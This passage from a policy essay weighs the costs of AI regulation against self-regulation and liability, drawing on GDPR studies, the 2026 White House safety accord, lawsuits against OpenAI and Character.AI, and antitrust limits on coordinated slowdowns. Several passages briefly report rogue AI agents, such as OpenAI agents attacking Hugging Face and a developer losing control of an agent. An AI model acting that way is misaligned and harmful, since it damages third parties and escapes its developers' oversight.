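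Other estimates are much higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats estimates that the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 per system, or add 17% to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17% to a 2021 publication by Moritz Laurer and colleagues. They calculated it for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, by comparing about €29,000 of compliance work with a development cost of €170,000.

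The 17% figure makes no sense for a frontier model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of individual training programs in the hundreds of millions of dollars. If one cost $500 million, 17% would be $85 million, enough to employ more than 400 lawyers for a year at about $100 an hour.

Most American estimates are in hours of work. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart 2025), an article for the free-market American Enterprise Institute (AEI), examines a rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden's order but never put into force. It would have required frontier developers to report to the department every quarter. The department expected this to take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology lobby groups replied that this estimate was far too low.

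Rinehart then asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours compliance would take. AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* applies a similar method to the RAISE Act. These estimates are guesses, and for the federal rule the highest was four times the lowest. But official estimates are not reliable either. Rinehart cites a government audit that found one paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

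| Rule | Who made the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (2023 draft) | The Future Society | €0.8–1.4 million per model, or 1.34% of the investment for the smallest models studied and 0.07% for the largest |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Studies from 2021 that later papers repeat | Up to €400,000 per system, or 17% of development costs |
| Proposed federal reporting rule | Commerce Department | 333 hours a year per company, if 15 companies report |
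| Proposed federal reporting rule | Three chatbots, for Rinehart | 280 to 1,140 hours in the first year |
| Proposed federal reporting rule | The head of Pundi X, a payments company | $570,000 to $815,500 a year |
| New York's RAISE Act | Chatbots, for AEI | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year |

The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 lists costs to the state, such as enforcing whistleblower protections. The RAISE estimate is a better guide to what developers might spend to comply with SB 53, because New York copied much of California's text. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that the two laws are so alike that developers do not yet face the large extra burden opponents of state laws predicted. This could change if other states write different rules, which is the best cost argument for a single national standard, though not for having no standard.

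Even the highest American figure, $815,500 a year, is small for the companies concerned. Most of SB 53's duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue, and for a company of that size the figure is 0.16% of revenue. For Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate, it is about 0.001%.

A rule's total cost depends more on how many companies it covers than on how many hours each must spend complying. If 15 developers each spent $815,500, the total would be about $12 million. Rinehart also reports California's estimate that new rules under its consumer privacy law would cost about $3.4 billion in the first year. Those rules cover cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions at up to 52,326 businesses. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* estimates, also with chatbots' help, that a broad bill on automated decisions would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million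 over ten years. Warnings that AI regulation will cost billions may well be right about broad laws like these, but the figure is irrelevant to a law that covers a few frontier developers.

California's legislators had already left the most expensive requirements out of SB 53. The governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, that bill would have required yearly outside audits, as well as safety protocols and a shutdown capability before training could begin. It also set fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation. On a $100 million training run, that fine could have reached $10 million, ten times SB 53's maximum.

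### Delay, and paperwork that AI can do

AI may soon reduce compliance costs further. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a January 2026 paper whose two authors place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over regulation, argues that AI agents will be able to test models, watch for incidents and write the required reports. The paper proposes that a law could take effect only once AI can do most of the work of complying with it. Because a regulator could measure compliance costs, the wait would have a clear end, unlike a wait for economic benefits to appear. The proposal would also suit the benefits-first position quite well, because the same progress that makes AI useful would make the law cheap to comply with.

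But automation can't shorten a waiting period. If a law makes developers hold a model back for six months, they lose six months no matter how quickly an agent fills in the forms. Reviews can also grow far beyond what legislators intended. The paper cites a 2014 government report that found American agencies took 1,675 days on average to prepare the environmental impact statements required for major projects. It also cites estimates that quality-control rules add 23% to the cost of concrete and 41% to the cost of steel in nuclear plants. John Cochrane's nuclear example is strongest on this point. A licence that takes three months to get in a law's first year might take twelve in its tenth, and nobody can rule that out by reading the statute.

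### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

The best-studied recent technology law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data and lets authorities fine companies up to 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger.

In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from mid-2016 to late 2019. About a third of available apps disappeared when the EU's privacy law took effect, and the rate of new apps then fell by 47.2%. New apps that would have reached 10,000 or 100,000 installs declined almost as much as new apps overall, which suggests that developers can't tell in advance which apps will succeed. A rule that discourages half of new apps therefore prevents many successes as well as failures. Using a model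 of how users choose apps and when developers enter the market, Janßen and colleagues estimate that the law reduces consumer surplus, the value users get beyond what they pay, by 32% in the long run.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) dispute the cause. Google began removing outdated and low-quality apps from its Play Store around the same time, and Apple's store, which European users could also reach, had no comparable drop in its number of apps. The Play Store also lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect, which looks much more like a purge by Google than thousands of separate decisions by developers.

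The objection seriously weakens the finding that a third of apps left because of the law. It weakens the finding on new apps less, because Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, where Google's purge can't have been responsible. They also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. But the GDPR covers anyone with European users, so there were no unaffected apps to compare them with, and the decline in new apps began before the law took effect. Developers may have been preparing for it, or the market may have been filling up. The law probably deterred many new apps, though it may not explain the whole decline.

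Little of this applies to frontier developers. Someone who makes an app in the evenings may give up over a few thousand euros in legal fees, but a company that spends hundreds of millions on a model will not. The GDPR also limited how developers could earn money, and 38% of the surveyed developers who relied on advertising reported lower revenue. But a duty to report accidents would not change a developer's prices or products. The finding would apply much better to a law that covered everyone who builds a product on top of a frontier model, because there are many such companies, many of them are tiny, and nobody can predict which will succeed.

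Investors also reacted to the GDPR. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) compared venture-capital deals in the EU with those in the United States and elsewhere before and after the law, using data from January 2014 to April 2019. The number of monthly deals in the EU fell 26.1% relative to the United States, and 30.3% among companies up to three years old, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021).

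That design is stronger than the app study's, because most American start-ups had less exposure to the law. Comparing Europe with the rest of the world gave similar results, so an American investment boom can't easily explain them. But the data cover less than a year after the law took effect, and the effects were larger in the first six months than afterward. Part of the loss may have been a pause while investors waited to see how regulators would behave. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues later found that American investors in particular had pulled back from Europe and that investors had shifted toward companies closer to home.

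Frontier developers raise so much money that a similar reaction seems unlikely. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic still committed to spending about $895 billion. The law may have reduced investment, but not enough to stop the largest build-out in the industry's history. Two of the explanations that INFORMS reports are more useful for writing AI rules. Investors did not know what would count as compliance, and authorities in different member states could enforce the law differently. A vague American rule that fifty states interpret separately could cause both problems again.

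### French firms that stay below 50 employees

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studies how rules that apply only above a certain company size can discourage innovation, a cost that compliance budgets don't include. When a French company reaches 50 employees, it must create a works council with its own budget, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Many companies stop growing just before that point. If innovation makes a company grow, a company with 49 employees has a reason not to innovate.

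In French patent data, the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees, as predicted. Those firms might differ from others in some unrelated way, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at what happened when foreign demand for a company's exports suddenly rose. Companies normally respond by innovating more, but those just below the threshold responded much less. Using a model of the whole economy, the economists estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce total innovation by 5.7%, which would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%.

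Incremental innovation fell, but companies produced as many radical inventions as before, perhaps because an invention that will grow a company from 49 employees to 500 is worth having even if the company must then set up a works council. Frontier AI developers mostly hope for radical inventions, so the French result suggests that a moderate burden would not deter them much.

The French rules also differ from SB 53 in how their cost grows. A works council's budget must be at least 0.3% of payroll, so it rises with every hire and acts as a tax on growth, while the cost of a safety report is mostly fixed. For an AI developer with $500 million in revenue and a 10% profit margin, paying $815,500 a year would take 1.6% of profit, which is not far below the French burden. If the company grew tenfold at the same margin, that share would fall to 0.16%. A developer might delay crossing the threshold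 for a few months, but it would have little reason to stay below it permanently.

Thresholds based on computing power are easier to avoid. A company could train a model with slightly less than 10^26 operations, or it could fine-tune an existing model, which means improving it with further training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) argues that a rule could also cover fine-tuning that uses more than 15% of the original computing and still spare individuals and small organizations, because that much fine-tuning would cost over $15 million for a model at the threshold.

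### The race with China

In June 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and could lose that lead through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). Vice President Vance raised the same concern in September when reporters asked him about calls for a pause, according to IANS.

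If the American lead is as short as Sacks believes, a licence requirement could eliminate much of it. If every American model had to wait three months for approval and Chinese models did not, the American lead in released models would fall to between three and six months. It would fall only once, because developers would work on the next model while they waited for approval of the last. Their research lead would shrink only if lost sales left them less money to spend on research.

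Limits on development are more dangerous to the lead because their effect accumulates. If American progress slowed by a fifth while China's continued at full speed, a lead of six to nine months would disappear in 30 to 45 months. Chinese developers would probably slow down somewhat too, since they learn from American models. Requiring incident reports and published safety plans would not shorten the lead. *Sovereign by necessity?* attributes half to two-thirds of the cost of developing frontier models to hardware and most of the rest to research staff. This suggests that developers are limited mainly by their supply of chips and researchers, and reporting takes up very little of either.

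Critics of Sacks's argument reply that China also regulates AI, as Eco-Business emphasizes, and has nearly caught up anyway. That disproves the claim that any binding rule would make a country lose the AI race, though some rules still might. China's assessments of chatbots are largely political and may not slow research much. An American limit on training could well be a greater burden than anything China requires of its companies.

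Sacks's position is narrower than his warning. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he preferred product liability to government approval of models. He also told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop asking for anything in return for slowing down. But a voluntary slowdown by the leading American developers would let China catch up just as fast as one required by law. Someone who can accept a voluntary slowdown must either think the American lead can survive it or object to government approval for other reasons.

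### Whether large companies want rules to keep out rivals

Vance's "Trojan horse" remark expresses an old suspicion that large companies may welcome costly rules if those rules hurt their smaller rivals more, as rules with fixed costs do. The Future Society's figures illustrate this disparity, although the group published them to defend regulation. Compliance costs equal 1.34% of the investment in the smallest models it studied and 0.07% in the largest, a nineteenfold difference.

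The GDPR provides some evidence that new rules can favor large companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that soon after the law took effect, websites used about 15% fewer outside technology providers, such as advertising and analytics services, and the market became about 17% more concentrated. Google's share grew at the expense of smaller providers, although Google had not asked for the law. By the end of 2018, websites were using as many providers as before the law.

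For AI, the most suspicious episode came in May 2023, when Sam Altman asked a Senate committee to create an agency that would license the most powerful models. OpenAI led the industry then, and a licensing requirement could have protected its position. But Altman also told the senators that the rules should spare smaller companies, and in 2025 he told another committee that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. More rivals were close behind OpenAI by then, so if he had wanted licensing to keep out competitors, he should have wanted it more.

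The American Innovators Network, a trade group for start-ups, claims in *Protect New York's Tech Economy* that the RAISE Act would "crush small startups with compliance burdens". That is hard to reconcile with the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, which Loring (2026) describes in *New York's RAISE Act*. Few people would call a company of that size a small start-up. Rules that apply only to the largest models would also cover few companies. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, fewer than ten developers in the world had trained a model with more than 1.5 × 10^25 operations in early 2025.

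Even with size thresholds, safety rules could still favor the largest companies. Training with 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023, but it becomes cheaper as chips improve, so a threshold based only on operations will gradually reach smaller companies. SB 1047 would have avoided this by also requiring that the training cost more than $100 million. A hospital or bank may also demand the same safety documents from an exempt start-up that the law requires from Anthropic. And a revenue threshold can't protect the second-largest developer from the largest. If licensing reviewers gained their experience on one company's models, they might approve its next model faster than a competitor's unfamiliar design.

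Vance's suspicion is therefore most reasonable for licensing and least reasonable for disclosure and reporting laws that exempt small firms. A company's motives for supporting either kind of rule are poor evidence of what the rule will do. Legislators can find that out by checking which companies the rule covers and what compliance would cost those companies.

### How rules could increase the benefits

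Some supporters of regulation argue that rules would increase AI's benefits. Buyers often can't tell a safe AI system from a dangerous one. If a hospital can't check a developer's claims, it may buy nothing, and a careful developer then earns no more than a careless one. A required test or audit could give the hospital a reason to buy, much as early air passengers were more willing to board once the government licensed pilots and aircraft. The Future Society made this case in 2023, warning that weak guarantees about general-purpose models could discourage businesses from building on them.

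The argument that rules build trust is plausible, but it has much less evidence behind it than the argument about costs. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* describes safety and innovation as reinforcing each other but measures neither. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions companies' role in building legitimacy and trust alongside the costs they must bear. The September polls showed widespread distrust of AI companies, yet many people who distrust them use their products every day. If privacy rules build trust, the GDPR should have made people more confident in apps, but Janßen and colleagues estimate that it reduced app use by about 30% in the long run.

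There is better evidence that regulation sometimes encourages innovation in other ways. Aghion and colleagues cite research by Viral Acharya and co-authors, who found more innovation in American states that made it harder to dismiss workers. One possible reason is that employees put more effort into new ideas when their employer can't easily fire them and keep the results. Aghion and colleagues also cite a 1995 argument by Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde that some environmental rules lead companies to find better methods. A safety rule could do the same for research on controlling AI, since a developer that had to prove it could control a model would pay for better ways to do so.

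The more a rule costs, the more extra trust it must create to make up for it. If the developer with $500 million in revenue keeps half of each extra dollar of sales after the cost of running the model, it would recover $815,500 in compliance costs if its sales rose by a third of 1%. A few cautious hospitals or banks might be enough. A three-month wait for a licence would cost a model about 29% of its revenue, based on Cochrane's half-life figure, so sales over the rest of the model's life would have to be 41% higher to recover the loss. Official approval might persuade some customers who would otherwise never buy, but there is no evidence yet of an effect that large.

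## Whether companies and the courts can keep AI safe without new rules

Even a cheap safety rule is pointless if something else already does its job. The third premise of the benefits-first position is that self-regulation, meaning safety standards that companies set and enforce on themselves, will prevent most accidents, and that liability will make companies pay for the rest.

### The case for trusting developers and courts

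Developers know their own systems better than any official does, because they see test results that nobody outside the company sees. They can also change a safeguard overnight, while a federal agency usually needs a year or more to change a rule. And they risk losing customers if their safeguards fail, since a bank whose records leak through one company's model can switch to a rival's.

Courts can deal with much of what customers overlook. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes has as much reason to prevent an accident as society does. Legislators then don't have to guess which accidents will happen, and the company can choose the cheapest precaution that works. Companies can also be sued for mistakes that no rule covers.

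Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument in September 2026, when he promised that the government would not become a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers...*). He held OpenAI's management responsible for its agents' attack on Hugging Face and said of the companies, "They can slow down any time they want to." When an interviewer asked him in October about executives who call for regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*).

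David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, agrees that safety is up to developers. He says the fear of AI is "becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview with Bloomberg, Sacks sided with Lina Khan, the Federal Trade Commission chair under President Biden, who wants developers to face civil and even criminal cases if they release unsafe technology. He also said he would accept some narrow regulation, and he favored standards for transparency and audits, provided that the auditors are independent of every AI company.

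Sacks is closer to those who want guardrails now than his talk of panic suggests, because disclosure and outside audits are both guardrails and he did not ask to see jobs or growth first. Trump has commissioned a report on AI risks from the council, so Sacks's view of audits may have some influence.

The claim that developers know best is only partly true. OpenAI itself writes in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that the federal government has capabilities "no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence and expertise in defending against biological and nuclear weapons. For example, a developer can test whether its model gives accurate instructions for growing a pathogen, but it can't easily find out which groups are trying to grow one.

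### The White House accord

The most ambitious attempt at self-regulation so far is the accord that company heads signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. Trump posted the two-page text, titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on his social media site, and Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of it. Six executives signed alongside Trump: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models agreed to set up four layers of control:

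1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the same controls.
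4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor and makes sure the company acts on them.

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. They wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they would carry out the steps either way. Citing this document against regulation is odd, since the companies accepted that its contents could become law.

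The safety accord that Trump and six AI companies signed has no legal force for now. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Existing law could still give the promises some indirect force. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers about its audits. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety plans they publish, so a company that wrote the accord's audits into its plan could face a penalty for skipping them.

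The outside auditor matters most because the other three layers consist of people whom the company employs or its shareholders elect. But the accord calls for companies to "partner with" an auditor, which leaves the choice to them. The auditor checks whether a company's own controls operate as intended, not whether they are strict enough. Its findings go to the board, and the four steps don't include publishing them. Public companies also choose their accountants, but federal law bars those accountants from selling many other services to the same client, and a public board inspects their work.

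An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests how much auditors' independence matters. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Sacks's condition about independence is therefore the most important part of an audit rule, and the accord doesn't secure it.

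Other industries have had mixed results with self-regulation. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal killed thousands of people, American chemical companies started a program called Responsible Care, which at first had no real penalties. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than companies that had not joined. The nuclear industry did better. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators founded an institute that inspects and rates every plant, and the industry's insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Operators also answer to a federal regulator that can shut a plant down. The accord is more like early Responsible Care, because nobody has announced a penalty for ignoring it.

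Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies had already taken or promised some of the accord's steps. Seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, and others joined later. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping those commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 50%. Because the scores depend on disclosure, a company may have done more than it told the public.

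Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the new accord. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), his administration had not said by early November how it would monitor the companies.

### When the threat of a lawsuit is strong enough

If self-regulation fails, the third premise depends on liability. The economist Steven Shavell set out the standard comparison in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), which asks when lawsuits prevent accidents better than safety rules do. He identified four considerations:

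- Who knows more about the risk. If the company does, liability works better, because a regulator may demand the wrong precaution.
- Whether the company could pay for the full harm. If it could not, part of the loss never enters its calculations, and rules work better.
- Whether the company would actually face a suit. Victims may not know who harmed them, the harm may be spread thinly over many people, or the evidence may have disappeared. All of these favor rules.
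- What each system costs to run. Liability is usually cheaper, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator must supervise everybody all the time.

Invented numbers can illustrate the problem of paying. Suppose an AI accident would cost $100 billion and has a 1% chance of happening each year, so the expected loss is $1 billion a year. A precaution that costs $0.3 billion a year would halve that chance, reducing the expected loss by $0.5 billion a year. The company should adopt it, because society would save $0.2 billion a year after paying for the precaution.

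But a company with $10 billion in assets can lose only $10 billion. Its expected loss is $0.1 billion a year, so halving the chance of losing everything saves it $0.05 billion a year. Doing so would cost six times that much, so the company declines. Even a careful, well-informed company could make this choice.

| What the company could lose | Yearly saving from the precaution if it would certainly have to pay | Yearly saving if it would have to pay half the time |
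|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $0.05 billion | $0.025 billion |
| $60 billion | $0.3 billion | $0.15 billion |
| $100 billion or more | $0.5 billion | $0.25 billion |

The precaution breaks even for a company with $60 billion to lose if victims always win in court. If they win only half the time, even a company that could pay the full $100 billion would refuse the precaution, because it would cost $0.3 billion and save only $0.25 billion in expected damages.

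The wealth of the largest AI developers strengthens the case for liability more than its critics usually admit. Investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at hundreds of billions of dollars, and Google could survive a $100 billion judgment. Liability should give such companies a strong reason to prevent accidents of that size, as long as the victims can win in court. It gives smaller developers much less reason, and the incentive weakens for every developer as the possible harm grows. The swarm of agents that Amodei fears could do more damage than any developer could pay for, and no court could collect compensation for a catastrophe that killed a large share of humanity.

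Winning may also be difficult. In most American states, a business that has lost only money, with no injury or damaged property, generally can't recover it under negligence law from someone it has no contract with. If rogue AI agents took down a payment network, thousands of shops might lose a week's sales and have no claim. Contracts can limit liability too. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers and, by one insurer's estimate, cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines put its loss at $500 million, but CrowdStrike said their contract capped its liability at less than $10 million.

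Lawmakers and courts could strengthen liability. Lawmakers could require developers to carry insurance, so that an insurer with money at stake would inspect their precautions. But that requirement would be a new rule, so anyone who relies on it concedes that existing law is not enough. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts use punitive damages to make companies pay in advance for the risk of disasters too large to compensate. If a $10 million accident revealed a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, the court would add $100 million (0.0001 × $1 trillion). That would be ten times the actual damage, and the Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive awards of more than nine times the damage will rarely be constitutional.

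New EU rules on strict product liability will apply from December 9, 2026, Constantin reports. An injured person will have to show that a product, including software, was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Only individuals can claim, so the rules would not have helped a company like Hugging Face.

Shavell concluded that governments should often use both safety rules and liability. Rules set a minimum where companies can't pay for the harm they cause or victims can't sue, and liability encourages precautions that regulators never thought of. His argument for combining them applies to large AI accidents, since developers know a lot about their models but could cause more harm than they could pay for.

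### The lawsuits against OpenAI and Character.AI

States are already taking OpenAI to court over safety. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) describes their allegations that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The states allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. More than a dozen private suits make similar claims. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

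These cases support Bessent's view that companies already answer to the law, but much of their legal argument is that companies misled customers. That argument would be weak against a company that openly warns that its models may be dangerous, as Anthropic does.

California's suit of November 16 is a better test. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If California wins, developers will learn that a court can punish them for losing control of an agent. But the state filed the suit four months after the attack, and cases of this size commonly take years. By the time a court rules, the model will probably be obsolete, and OpenAI will have trained several more without knowing what the law required.

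Character.AI, a service that lets users chat with invented characters, shows that lawsuits can help change an AI product, but also that the change can come long after the harm. In February 2024 a 14-year-old user in Florida killed himself, and his mother sued that October. A federal judge let her product-liability claims proceed in May 2025. That November, about 21 months after the boy's death, the company barred users under 18 from open-ended chats. Pressure from regulators played a part in that decision, and the lawsuits very probably did too. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle with the mother and several other families, as did Google, a richer company that had hired Character.AI's founders.

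Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12. In early December, a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The bid is about 3% of the company's former valuation, so a valuation is a poor guide to what victims can collect. Bankruptcy stops most pending suits, and injured people usually share with other creditors whatever remains after secured lenders are paid. The buyer in such a sale often takes the business free of old claims. Character.AI promised in its announcement that the service will keep running and that the buyer will not receive accounts or data belonging to users under 18.

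A bankruptcy doesn't prove that the victims will go unpaid, since insurance or a partner like Google may cover some claims. But it does illustrate Shavell's second consideration, that a company may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes. The harm in these cases was terrible for a few families, but it was far less than $100 billion.

### Promises that companies changed

A company can abandon a voluntary promise whenever it wants. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a four-year project on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the project's team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders resigned. Fortune reported that the team never received that much computing power.

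Anthropic's policy change matters more because the company had made the most demanding promise. Under its 2023 safety policy, it would pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while less careful ones went ahead, the world could become less safe. OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it would first confirm that the risks had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly.

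Anthropic's argument is reasonable and consistent with Amodei's call in September for everyone to slow down together. But in making it, Anthropic also concedes the main objection to self-regulation, that a company's standards depend on what its least careful rival does. In November, critics cited the change in a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster development. Even SB 53 would not have prevented the change, because it lets a developer rewrite its safety plan if the developer publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

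A company can also fall short without changing its written policy. David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI after more than three years there, had helped write its framework for dangerous abilities and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier releases. In an essay of October 3, which 证券时报's *白宫大动作，万亿赛道，传来重磅消息* (2026) summarizes, he called the company's culture broken. He praised his former colleagues as smart people who tried to make the right choices, but wrote that OpenAI rushed from one release to the next with less caution than the technology needed. He wants AI companies to copy aviation and nuclear power, where several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.

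OpenAI told reporters that it was making its research and testing environments more secure, working more with outside evaluators and improving the real-time monitoring of its models. It also said it would not let its models' abilities outgrow its capacity to manage them safely. One former employee's judgment can't settle which account is right, though few people were in a better position to judge. An outside auditor with access to the test records could say more, which is a reason to take that part of the accord seriously.

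Some evidence also supports the companies' side. Rugaber and colleagues report that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the accord. Altman said the company was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model". Developers do sometimes give up revenue for safety, but it is less certain that they will when the delay is long and a rival is about to overtake them.

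### Slowing down alone or together

Bessent is right that no law stops a company from slowing down. The market may punish it, though. Suppose two developers are choosing their pace, and Company A's yearly profit, in billions of dollars, depends on both choices:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company A slows down | 8 | 2 |
| Company A races | 10 | 5 |

Company A earns more by racing, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and earn 5 each, although each would earn 8 if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The figures also leave out any harm to the public, which economists call an externality because it falls on people outside the transaction.

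Strong enough liability could change the outcome. If racing added $4 billion a year in expected lawsuits, Company A would earn $6 billion or $1 billion by racing and $8 billion or $2 billion by slowing down, depending on what its rival does, so it would slow down. At $1 billion it would still race. Slowing down also hurts a company less in real markets than in this table, since some customers will pay for a safer product. But a company with computing bills as large as Anthropic's can't easily let its sales fall behind.

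Antitrust law gets in the way of the obvious solution, which is for the companies to agree on a slower pace. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually treat an agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal whatever its purpose. In 1978 an engineers' society told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favor of competition.

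The president's hosting of the September meeting also gives the companies little legal protection. In 1940, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and encouraged their joint purchases, but the Supreme Court ruled that informal approval gave them no immunity. Companies may share safety research and write joint technical standards, which courts judge more leniently, and they may lobby together for a law. They risk violating antitrust law when they agree on how much computing to use or when to release a model.

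Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Bessent and Sacks have described the companies' requests as attempts to escape responsibility, and 凤凰网 reports that Sacks complained the companies were bargaining over a basic duty. But an antitrust waiver would let companies discuss a slowdown without excusing them from paying for any harm they caused. If the government refuses a waiver while telling the companies to slow down, each company would have to do so alone.

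On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). They allege that public support for an AI slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. The case looks weak if it rests only on public statements, since similar opinions do not prove an agreement and the law protects requests for government action. But even a weak case can lead a company's lawyers to forbid useful conversations, because a plaintiff who wins receives three times the damages.

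Under an antitrust waiver, companies that meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices, or set a pace that suits the leaders and holds back everyone else. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission set a good precedent in 2014, when they issued guidance to reassure companies that wanted to share information about cyberattacks. Similar guidance would probably be enough for exchanging test results. An agreement to slow down would need an act of Congress, unless a rule set the same limit for everyone and made the agreement unnecessary.

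### The independence of the federal testing center

If companies can't fully police themselves, the government has to be able to check on them. In the United States, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, does most of this work. The center is poorly funded. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $10 million in under an hour and a half.

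The center also lacks a permanent leader. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By August, members of Congress were asking why the center had stopped publishing its findings on how safely AI systems performed. OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, which counts against the idea that the companies only want weak supervision.

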